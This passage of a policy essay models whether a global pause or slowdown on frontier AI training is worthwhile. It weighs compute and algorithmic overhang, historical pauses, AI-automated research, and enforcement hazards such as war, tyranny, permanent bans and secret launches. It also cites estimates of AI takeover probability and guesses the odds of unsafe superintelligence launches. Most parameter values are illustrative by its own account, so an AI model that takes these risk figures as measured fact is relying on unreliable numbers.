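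OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) used overhang as a reason to build AGI soon, arguing that an early arrival would probably mean a slower takeoff because fewer spare chips would be available. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the same idea, arguing that time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some years before takeoff to have more during it. It also argues that a moratorium on large training runs adds directly to the overhang.

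The argument for hurrying works only if the number of chips grows at about the same rate whether or not AI companies hurry. But OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that the rush to build AGI was itself adding to the supply of chips. OpenAI has since said that it expects AGI to come through steady improvement rather than one dramatic leap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. A long pause would interrupt that improvement, so there is reason to worry about a jump afterwards even if the argument for hurrying fails.

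Bostrom adds a more extreme possibility, in which a pause holds until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware. Governments would then have no practical way to control it. Ending the pause gradually would not help, because people would not need permission to use computers they already owned.

### Would the overhang really build up?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that goes into better AI. Chip makers would build fewer factories, investors would fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field. In a comment on the essay, a critic multiplied 64-fold better hardware, 64-fold better algorithms and 8-fold higher spending to get a combined factor of about 32,000 after a three-year pause. The author replied that all three figures depend on demand from AI companies, and asked whether those companies would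 keep raising their budgets through a pause that might last ten years.

The critic fairly pointed out that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and for running existing models. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top AI companies, and a business with paying customers would keep buying chips to serve them. But investors who pay for very rapid growth are partly betting on much better models, which a five-year ban would rule out. Installed compute would probably keep growing during a training pause, but by much less than a thousandfold.

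Developers also need practice. AI Impacts suggests that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, but doesn't know how much better. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many techniques work in small runs but fail in large ones. A developer with 1,000 times more compute would take a year to use all of it if it scaled up in three tenfold steps and spent four months training and examining a model at each step. A reckless developer might skip steps, but would risk wasting an enormous amount of money on a model that didn't work.

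A regulator could slow the jump further by raising the limit in stages. If each year's limit allowed four times as much compute as the last, developers would need five years to scale up a thousandfold. Stages would do less to slow progress from better algorithms, because developers could use those immediately in training runs within the existing limit. Governments might also be unable to keep to the schedule. If a country outside the agreement was catching up, members would be under pressure to lift every limit at once.

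### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that had been improving steadily, stopped improving for an outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then caught up quickly because its inputs had improved in the meantime. The search found no good example.

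The land speed record came closest to a sudden advance after a pause. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little before 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record shot up for two years. It didn't quite reach its old trend, and then it stalled again. Optical cables showed a much neater pause and recovery, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once. American alcohol consumption was lower after Prohibition than before it, although industry in general had become much more efficient.

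In a later discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, its author also considered warships. The American navy may have shown something like an overhang between the world wars, but no other great power's navy did, and a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

Nobody expects nuclear power to catch up fully with its old cost trend if safety rules are relaxed. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before those rules made them much more expensive. Advocates hope that lighter rules could cut costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. The simplest overhang argument implies that the old trend continued in the background, in which case lighter rules would suddenly make reactors about a million times cheaper.

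AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one than jump ahead. That seems too confident. Governments fully lifted a ban on very few of these technologies, so there were few cases in which a jump could have appeared. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay also pointed out that most technologies improve through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop. AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Still, the evidence counts against treating a full and sudden catch-up as the normal result.

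Chess shows that better software can get much more out of old hardware. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a personal computer from 1994. But programmers made that progress over many years of open competition, so chess doesn't show what would happen after a ban.

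### How fast do algorithms improve?

The factor of 240 is based on an estimate of threefold progress a year, but recent estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that developers become about 60 times more efficient each year at matching existing models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that efficiency doubles only every 13 months if the size of the training run stays fixed.

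| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, fixed training runs | 1.9 | 25 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 243 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 100,000 |
| MIRI, matching existing models | 60 | 780 million |

The data behind such estimates are thin. GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart, performed about equally well, although GPT-5 had used roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one method could turn this comparison into an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

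MIRI's sixtyfold figure would be a poor guide to the size of a jump after a pause. Developers can match an existing model with much less compute by training a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. But the copy doesn't surpass the original, so distillation during a pause in frontier training would make today's best models easier to reproduce without helping developers build much better ones.

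The low estimate comes from a different finding, reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small language models with old and new methods to see where past gains came from. An earlier study had found that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, above all the transformer. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one.

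If that is right, the factors of 1,000 and 240 are not independent, so multiplying them is misleading. Some of the gain from algorithms would appear only as developers used the extra compute. Researchers who had to stay below a limit would also struggle to find out which ideas worked best above it. However, Gundlach and colleagues' training runs were tiny, and their conclusions about frontier models rely on extrapolating a very long way.

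The same finding also makes a sudden jump more plausible in one respect. Forethought points out that an idea that gives a threefold improvement under the limit might give a hundredfold improvement in a much larger run. Nobody could be sure of this until the limit went up, so regulators would struggle to predict the size of the jump.

### What Chinese models do and do not show

Chinese companies have built strong models with far fewer chips than their American competitors. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. But the gap in hardware is still large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

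These models show that developers can keep improving AI when chips are scarce, and that a limit on compute alone would let AI keep getting better for some time. They are weaker evidence about what researchers could do if nobody were training larger models, because Chinese companies could learn from stronger American models, partly through distillation, and a global pause would take that advantage away. The Chinese models also provide little evidence about whether AI would advance suddenly after a pause, since the United States has loosened its chip controls but never lifted them. A better test would be a company that worked under tight limits for years and then suddenly got as many chips as it wanted.

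### Could AI do the research during a pause?

Most arguments about overhang date from 2023, when people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of it. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

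A ban on training would leave existing AI systems running. Companies could use them to develop better algorithms, and every new data centre would let them run more copies. At threefold a year, algorithms would improve 243-fold over five years. If AI doubled the pace of research, the gain would be 59,000-fold (3^10), nearly a quarter of the original 250,000-fold, without any new chips for training.

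Research might not speed up so much. The automated researchers would have to test their ideas in small experiments, which may be a poor guide to large training runs. Millions of copies might also struggle to divide the work and combine the results, a limit that Epoch AI examined in July. Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold automated research back, but still gives about a 15% chance that it could improve efficiency 100,000-fold in one year.

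Developers would immediately use any of the new algorithms that worked in training runs below the legal limit, so AI could become dangerous during the pause even if everyone obeyed the rules. The algorithms that needed larger runs would make up the overhang. The growth of automated research also weakens the objection that a pause would drive researchers out of the field. Human researchers may leave for other careers and take years to replace, but a company can keep using AI systems for research as long as it has the chips to run them.

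### Which pauses would create an overhang?

The overhang would be largest if a global ban on big training runs did not restrict chip production or research, lasted for years and ended all at once. With compute and algorithms as we know them, it would probably be far smaller than 250,000-fold, but automated research could make it much larger than the historical record suggests.

If a pause banned only the release of new models, developers could keep training them and would have no catching up to do when the ban ended. But the public might then get several generations of progress at once.

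A pause by one company or country would create little global overhang, since everyone else would carry on. Policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas would create little or none, as AI Impacts points out, because developers would have no unused compute or ideas to draw on when the policy ends. A halt that covers chip production and research as well as training would also create little or none, provided that governments can enforce it. PauseAI wants to include hardware for this reason, and the MIRI draft restricts research, which would require monitoring researchers.

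Raising the limits gradually would prevent a sudden advance only if the agreement lasted long enough, and treaties on valuable weapons have often collapsed. If this one did, having limited chip production would still help, because nobody could quickly build five years' worth of missing chips.

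## How can enforcement hazards be entered in a model of delay?

Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but it also gives other disasters more time to happen. To weigh these effects, an analyst has to assign probabilities to war, tyranny, a permanent ban and overhang, and include them in the same calculation as launch risk. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so most of the values below are illustrative.

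### Launch risk against background hazard

The simplest model of delay, which Bostrom credits to Damon Binder (2021), includes only launch risk and background hazard. One way to write it is:

S(T) = exp(−bT) × (1 − p₀ exp(−rT))

Here exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. The other symbols are:

- S(T) is the chance that humanity gets through the delay and then launches superintelligence without an existential catastrophe.
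- T is the length of the delay in years.
- b is the background hazard, so exp(−bT) is the chance that nothing else ruins humanity's future during those T years.
- p₀ is the launch risk today.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces launch risk, which after T years is p₀ exp(−rT).

Suppose p₀ is 20% and r is 0.10, so launch risk halves about every seven years. Let b be 0.1% a year, which is close to Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers, or about 8% in total.

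Launching at once would have an 80% chance of success. Waiting a year would lower the launch risk from 20% to 18.1% and add a background hazard of only 0.1%, so the wait is clearly worthwhile.

The model assumes that somebody could launch superintelligence today, and that a successful launch ends the background hazard, because a superintelligence under human control could prevent pandemics and wars. If the background hazard b never falls, something will eventually destroy humanity if it keeps waiting. Launching at some point is therefore always better than never launching, however dangerous the launch.

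### Three entries for enforcement

Enforcing a slowdown changes the formula in three places:

S(T) = (1 − q) × exp(−(b + e)T) × (1 − k p₀ exp(−rT))

Imposing the slowdown has a one-off chance q of causing a catastrophe, and enforcement adds a yearly hazard e for as long as it lasts. The factor k is the amount by which overhang multiplies launch risk. If k = 2, a launch after the slowdown is twice as dangerous as it would be with the same amount of safety research and no overhang. Without a slowdown, q, e and T are zero, k is 1, and S is 80%.

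| Enforcement hazard | Entry | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| War with a country that refuses to join, or that loses its chip supply when the ban begins | q | Chance that the first confrontation ends in catastrophe |
| Strikes and sabotage over real or imagined cheating | e | Extra chance each year of a war from which humanity never recovers |
| Surveillance that grows into a lasting world tyranny | e | Chance each year that the tyranny becomes irreversible |
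| A ban that nobody can ever lift | e | Chance each year that the ban becomes permanent |
| A secret project that launches an unsafe superintelligence | e | Chance each year of a secret launch, times its launch risk |
| A sudden jump in capability when the ban ends | k | Launch risk after the jump, divided by launch risk without it |

If the chance of a secret launch is 0.4% a year, and 40% of such launches would end in catastrophe, secret projects add 0.16% a year to e. The formula slightly overstates this harm because it ignores the secret launches that turn out well.

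A smaller war may not belong in e. Suppose the United States bombs a Chinese data centre and the two countries stop fighting after a week. Humanity's future is still intact, but the two governments may stop sharing safety research and race each other to build superintelligence. The war would then lower r or raise k.

### The best length of a slowdown

Suppose that there is no overhang, so k = 1. When launch risk has fallen to p, further waiting reduces it by rp a year. Waiting also adds b + e of hazard a year, which makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, and the chance of that is 1 − p. The best time to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal:

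rp = (b + e)(1 − p), which gives p = (b + e)/(b + e + r)

Since p = p₀ exp(−rT), the best delay is:

T* = (1/r) ln[p₀(b + e + r)/(b + e)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, no delay helps. The one-off risk q does not appear in the formula because it is the same however long the slowdown lasts, so it affects only the decision whether to begin one.

| Enforcement hazard e, per year | Best delay in years | Launch risk by then | Chance of success | One-off risk q that would cancel the gain |
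|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1 | 1.0% | 96.1% | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 23.2 | 2.0% | 93.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.5% | 12.6 | 5.7% | 87.5% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 7.0 | 9.9% | 83.4% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 1.4 | 17.4% | 80.2% | 0.3% |

When e is 2%, the best possible slowdown is barely better than launching immediately. No delay helps once b + e reaches rp₀/(1 − p₀), which is 2.5% a year in this example.

That limit depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence is. It is about 0.5% a year if launch risk is 5% today, and 10% a year if launch risk is 50%. Two people could therefore agree on how large the enforcement hazards are and still disagree about whether to accept them.

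### Where might half a per cent a year come from?

An e of 0.5% is large if war is the only hazard it counts. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000, or 0.001% a year. If enforcement added ten times that annual risk, e would be 0.01%, and the best delay would fall only from 30 years to 29.

The other hazards could add more. Bryan Caplan's guesses imply that if enforcement raised the chance of a single world government by four percentage points, the chance of lasting totalitarianism would rise by about one point, or 0.08% a year over a 12.6-year slowdown. A 3% chance that the ban becomes permanent during the same period adds 0.24% a year. Including 0.16% for secret launches and 0.01% for war, the total is 0.49% a year.

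In this example, about four-fifths of e comes from secret launches and a permanent ban, and only a fiftieth comes from war. Different guesses would change these shares, but war's share is small mainly because S excludes wars from which humanity could recover.

An analyst could redefine catastrophe to include such wars, but would then have to include them in b as well. If b and e were each 1% a year, the best delay would be under two years. That calculation assumes that a war that kills a billion people is as bad as extinction, which is hard to defend. It would be better to give each outcome its own value.

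### How much overhang would cancel the gain?

With e at 0.5% and a delay of 12.6 years, the slowdown raises the chance of success from 80% to 87.5%. That gain disappears if k is above about 2.4. If k is high, governments could wait longer so that safety research reduces launch risk further. A slowdown of about 27 years could still break even with a k of 4.4.

But a longer pause may also build a larger overhang. Suppose k starts at 1 and grows by 4% a year. After allowing for overhang, safety research then lowers launch risk by only about 6% a year, and the best result is an 84% chance of success after a 13-year delay. If k grows by 7.6% a year or more, no delay improves the chance of success.

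Hazards that are tolerable separately can together cancel most of the gain from delay. A one-off risk of 3% and a k of 1.5 are each well below their break-even values, but together they lower the chance of success after 12.6 years to 82.3%, which removes about 70% of the original gain.

Overhang could even reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that developers have more compute after a pause and pass through each level of capability faster, so the world spends fewer months with each dangerous model. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%, even if safety researchers learned nothing during it. This is equivalent to a k of about 0.94.

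In Gan's example, a pause that began after month 12.8 and in which nobody learned anything would raise the risk, because the model in use during the pause would be too dangerous. The result also assumes that moving to a stronger model twice as fast does not make the step more dangerous overall. If moving faster makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about overhang expect, k could still be well above 1.

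### Slowdowns that grow riskier or end early

The formula treats e as constant, but enforcement would probably become more dangerous each year if response windows shrank during a pause, as they do in Gan's model of agreements. If e starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, the best delay is 7.9 years. The average e over that period is about 0.5%, as in the earlier example, but the best delay is almost five years shorter because the later years are the most dangerous.

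A slowdown may also end sooner than governments planned. Suppose they aim for 12.6 years with e at 0.5%, but the agreement has a 20% chance of collapsing each year, and somebody launches superintelligence as soon as it collapses. The slowdown would then last 4.2 years on average, and the chance of success would be 84% instead of 87.5%. This calculation leaves out overhang, which could make a sudden collapse worse than a planned ending.

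Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, and then to slow as they solve the easier problems. A slowdown of AI development that began long before such a system existed would add enforcement hazard every year while r was still low.

The result also depends on how launch risk declines. If safety research removed two percentage points of launch risk each year until none was left, the best delay with e at 0.5% would be ten years, with a 94% chance of success. The exponential formula gives a lower figure because it assumes each year of research removes less risk than the last.

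### Why enforcement hazard is not background hazard

During a slowdown, the background hazard b and the enforcement hazard e have the same effect, and the formula for the best delay adds them. Treating enforcement hazard as part of the background, however, would hide much of the harm enforcement does.

The enforcement hazard, e, begins only when the policy does. Suppose that nobody could build superintelligence for another ten years anyway. Without a slowdown, the world would face only b during that time, a total risk of about 1%. An analyst who had included an annual e of 0.5% in b would calculate that risk as 5.8%. The analyst would get the same figure with the slowdown, so enforcement would seem to add no risk.

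Enforcement hazard also ends when enforcement ends, even if superintelligence never arrives. With b alone, the chance of surviving a century without superintelligence is 90%. If governments enforced a ban for the first twenty years and then stopped, the chance would be 82%. If they enforced it for the whole century, the chance would be 55%. An analyst who added e to b would get 55% in every case.

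In this model, only a successful launch ends the background hazard, so a high b is a reason to launch sooner. A high e might instead be a reason to relax the inspections, rule out air strikes or repeal the ban.

Some countries would also face far more enforcement hazard than others. Suppose a government outside the agreement thinks enforcement gives it a 5% chance each year of being bombed or overthrown, and that a successful launch would end the threat. If it considers only its own survival, the formula for p implies that it should launch once launch risk falls to 34%. For humanity as a whole, with e at 0.5%, it is best to wait until the risk falls to 5.7%. Harsh enforcement could therefore make its targets more willing to gamble on an unsafe launch.

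### Strict enforcement and leakage

A government can choose how strictly to enforce a ban. Stricter enforcement raises some parts of e but lowers the part that comes from secret launches.

Suppose that at some ordinary level of strictness, enforcement itself adds a hazard of 0.1% a year and secret launches add 0.4%. Doubling the strictness doubles the first figure and halves the second:

| Strictness | Hazard from enforcement itself | Hazard from secret launches | Total e | Chance of success |
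|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.85% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 87.5% |
| Double | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 88.6% |
| Four times | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 87.5% |

In this example, doubling the ordinary level is best, and going further does more harm than good. Real hazards would not follow such a neat rule, but any estimate of e has to describe a single policy. A critic could get 0.8% by combining the strictest policy's surveillance with the ordinary policy's leakage, and a supporter could get 0.2% by doing the reverse, but no policy in the table has either total.

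Strictness can also affect r, because a ban that kept researchers away from powerful models or stopped them from publishing might slow safety research. If r fell from 0.10 to 0.05 with e at 0.5%, the best delay would be 12.5 years, almost the same as before, but the chance of success would fall from 87.5% to 82.8%. If r were below 0.024, no delay would help.

Leakage is a danger even when a country enforces its own rules perfectly. Gan's model of agreements includes two possible American rules, a monthly cap on risk and a limit on using the newest models for AI research. In the model, both rules make American development safer but raise the global chance of catastrophe if the rival keeps racing.

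### Counting each danger once

Several of the hazards overlap. If the United States bombs a suspected Chinese project, an analyst might count the war once under cheating, again under false alarms and a third time under great-power rivalry. It is safer to start with the outcome, such as a nuclear war over a data centre, and add up the separate ways it could happen.

One cause can raise both e and k. Better algorithms, for example, raise e by leading governments to extend surveillance, and raise k by adding to the overhang. An analyst should count both increases, because the first harm occurs during the ban and the second after it.

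The chance that China and the United States would fight over Taiwan even without an AI ban belongs in b, not in q or e. A slowdown could also prevent some wars by making each country less afraid that the other will overtake it. An analyst can subtract the risk of those wars from e or add it to the hazards of not slowing down, but should not do both.

Another common mistake is to treat a probability for a whole period as a yearly rate. A total probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly hazard of −ln(1 − P)/T. For example, a 10% chance of catastrophe over 20 years is about 0.5% a year. Entering 10% as e would make any slowdown look far more dangerous than the estimate implies.

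### What existing models include

Gan's model of risk ceilings assumes that developers follow the rules and that regulators can measure the danger, so it includes neither q nor e. It adds up the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). If safety research continues at its usual pace, pausing for a month at the start of the takeoff lowers H by 0.117. The benefit shrinks later in the takeoff and becomes a loss after month 15.9, because the current AI model is very dangerous by then and there is little development left for new safety research to protect. Any monthly enforcement hazard would reduce the benefit, so pausing would become harmful sooner.

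The AI Futures Project's worked example has no term for enforcement hazard either, but its figures can be used to calculate how large that hazard would have to be to cancel the benefit of regulation. The project guesses that the chance of AI takeover is 75% at full speed, and about 40% if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a limit. The chance of avoiding a takeover rises from 25% to 60%, so the one-off risk q would have to reach 1 − 0.25/0.60, or 58%. If the chance of takeover at full speed were only 25%, and the rules cut cumulative hazard in the same proportion, a q of 17% would be enough.

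The project suggests limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month. That is about 11% a year, more than twenty times an e of 0.5%. It warns that such a system would be vulnerable to government malice or incompetence, but doesn't estimate how likely either is.

Gan based the pace of safety research on the same example. At that pace, research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, which makes r about ten times the 0.10 assumed here. With e at 0.5% and launch risk at 20%, the best delay would then be 3.4 years, with a 97% chance of success. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A tenfold error in r could matter as much as any enforcement hazard.

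Bostrom comes closest to giving a number for something like e. One version of Bostrom's life-expectancy model doubles the yearly risk of death, from 2.5% to 5%, during a pause just before deployment, which shortens the best pause only modestly. But the added risk represents dangers such as new weapons made with advanced AI, and the model leaves out the ways Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire.

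The background hazard b may not stay constant either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that halting technological growth is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. New technology can provide protection, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. A slowdown that held back vaccines, for example, could keep b higher than it would otherwise be. A ban on only the largest AI models would have less of this effect if specialised medical AI kept improving.

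## How far does the answer depend on values and on the alternative to a slowdown?

In the model where S is the chance of success, a catastrophe matters only if it ruins humanity's long-run future. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would barely change S if the survivors rebuilt, while a peaceful ban that nobody could ever lift would count as a near-total loss. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might consider the war worse. The answer also depends on what would happen without a slowdown, because a race to build superintelligence could cause wars and tyranny too.

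### The same war under different values

A longtermist, who gives great weight to everyone who might live in the future, measures the risk of a war by multiplying its probability by the share of humanity's future it would destroy. Someone concerned with people alive today counts deaths and lost years of life instead.

These measures differ widely for a large nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* (2022) that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocked sunlight and crops failed. Some other researchers expect much less smoke. Five billion deaths would be more than 60% of people alive today, yet Toby Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000.

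That figure leaves out indirect harm. Ord calls great-power war a "risk factor", something that makes other existential catastrophes more likely, for instance by speeding up weapons research or ending cooperation. He put this century's existential risk at one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it, or 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. If the chance of such a war is one in three (an invented figure), a war would reduce the expected value of the future by about 5%.

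The table compares that war with two other outcomes. It assumes that humanity would otherwise have launched superintelligence successfully, and that life under the tyranny is half as good as life today.

| Outcome | Share of the long-run future lost | Share of existing people's normal lifespans lost | Share lost if superintelligence would let them live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills five billion people | 5% | 63% | 63% |
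| Bloodless world tyranny that never ends | Nearly 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Ban that nobody ever lifts | Nearly 100% | 0% | 97% |

In the earlier breakdown, e was about 0.5% a year, and war supplied only 0.01%, a fiftieth of the total. A 0.2% yearly chance of the war in the table would produce that figure. For someone who counts normal lifespans, the same war contributes 0.125%. The permanent ban then contributes nothing and the tyranny counts half as much, so the total falls to about 0.33%, and war makes up nearly two-fifths of it.

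The last column shows that someone who doesn't care about future generations might fear a permanent ban almost as much as a longtermist does, if superintelligence really could extend life that far.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give existing people the most years of life. In the simplest version of his model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance each year after a successful one. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of failure was below 97%. The threshold would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40.

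If people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay is:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). As before, p₀ is the launch risk and r is the pace of safety research. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With a launch risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

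Bostrom's model leaves out enforcement hazard. Suppose enforcing the delay creates a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which raises m₀ from 2.5% to 3%. The table compares the result with the survival model, using the same r and a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

| Launch risk today | Enforcement hazard per year | Best delay for existing people's life-years | Best delay for the long-run future |
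|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 37.7 years |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8.0 years | 21.1 years |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 29.0 years |
| 20% | 0.5% | No delay | 12.4 years |

When launch risk is 50%, the same hazard shortens the best delay by 1.4 years in Bostrom's model and by more than 16 years in the survival model. The difference comes from each model's baseline danger. Bostrom's model includes ordinary deaths, so another half a percentage point raises its death rate by only a fifth. The survival model leaves them out because new generations replace the old, so ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity's long-run future. Its hazard therefore starts at only 0.1% a year, and enforcement makes it six times as large. The best delay depends on the logarithm of the hazard, so this larger proportional increase shortens it far more.

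Enforcement hazards still matter to existing people. At a launch risk of 20%, waiting gains them so little that an enforcement hazard of about 0.22% a year is enough to rule out any delay, compared with about 2.5% a year in the survival model. At a launch risk of 50%, waiting is better in both models unless the enforcement hazard is above roughly 8% to 10% a year. People who think superintelligence is that dangerous could therefore agree on a slowdown of several years even if they disagreed about the value of future generations.

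Bostrom's death rate probably makes short delays look more harmful than they are. The model uses a rate of 2.5% a year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, a launch risk of 50% and no enforcement hazard, the best delay would be about 19 years, or somewhat less if the calculation accounted for people aging during the delay. At the 0.8% death rate, an enforcement hazard of 0.5% a year would shorten the best delay by about 4.5 years, compared with 1.4 years at the model's 2.5%.

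If the survival model leaves out the hazards of waiting, it can instead overstate the case for delay. Bostrom's older conclusion, cited by Barnett in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, is that reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a ten-million-year delay. This holds only if waiting is almost perfectly safe. At a combined hazard of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel the entire reduction.

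The best time to end a delay is when another year would add as much danger as it removes. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the AI Futures Project's scenarios, suggests a slightly different rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that a delay has gone on too long once the falling risk from AI and the rising risk from everything else "meet in the middle". In the survival model with a launch risk of 50% and an enforcement hazard of 0.5%, the accumulated danger of waiting equals the remaining launch risk after about 16 years, but the best delay is 21 years.

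### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, an early critic of Bostrom's paper, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges in the paper that he leaves future generations for later work, and he has since added that this work might never get done. Häggström thinks this acknowledgment isn't enough, because politicians or AI companies could act on the half that Bostrom chose to publish first.

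Häggström also argues that the paper ignores much of what existing people want. Bostrom accounts for people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. Häggström cares about future generations too, and doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

The model can include some concern for the long-run future. Suppose a person gives equal weight to the chance of a good long-run future and to the life expectancy of existing people, measured as a share of 1,400 years. With a launch risk of 50%, the best delay is 16.3 years, or 12.7 years with an enforcement hazard of 0.5%. Even someone who starts from the preferences of living people could therefore favour a much longer delay than Bostrom's model implies.

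Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. This objection can't be treated as another probability, because it concerns who may impose a risk, whatever its size. It also applies to enforcement. People in a country that never joined an agreement would not have consented to air strikes on its data centres, and most of the people who starved after a nuclear war would be in countries that had no part in the decision.

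### What would the race have done?

A slowdown creates only the danger that would not have existed without it. Its net hazard is therefore the chance of war, tyranny or another such catastrophe with the slowdown minus the chance without it. If racing to develop AI is more dangerous than slowing down, the net hazard is negative.

Supporters of a slowdown think the alternative would often be dangerous too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described the dangers of racing in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. One is a world war, because a nuclear-armed government that watched American AI improve might fear that the AI would soon find a way to neutralise its missiles. Another is concentrated power, because one to three companies might take over most of the world's work while choosing their AI systems'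 values in private. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and so encourage countries to strike first. Fearon described this motive for preventive war, which exists even without a ban.

Critics think that enforcement would be the greater danger. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose opposes even a global pause that achieved its goals, because of the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose has also put the existential risk from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%. The argument depends heavily on that low estimate, because even a slowdown that eliminated launch risk couldn't justify a larger total enforcement risk. A 2% chance of tyranny would be too high if the launch risk were 1.5%, but small by comparison if it were 50%.

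Kokotajlo rejects the idea that a slowdown would make dictatorship more likely. He argues that without a sudden takeoff, a six-month lead would not give one company or government overwhelming power, and that under Plan A, the project's proposed agreement, developers would have to publish how they trained their models. This is a good answer to the fear that somebody will seize power with AI, but a weaker one to Belrose, who is concerned about the power governments would need to enforce the rules everywhere.

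The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A could itself cause crises. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the AI chips the other had installed since signing it. The critique objects that the plan offers too few steps between arguing and destroying a large part of a rival's economy, and asks whether the result would be "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

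Comparing yearly hazards isn't enough to tell which path is safer, because the paths last for different lengths of time. Suppose a race takes three years and has a 2% chance each year of causing a war or tyranny that ruins the long-run future, for a total of about 6%. A slowdown with an enforcement hazard of 0.5% a year would reach the same total after 12 years, so its net hazard relative to the race would be negative only if it ended sooner.

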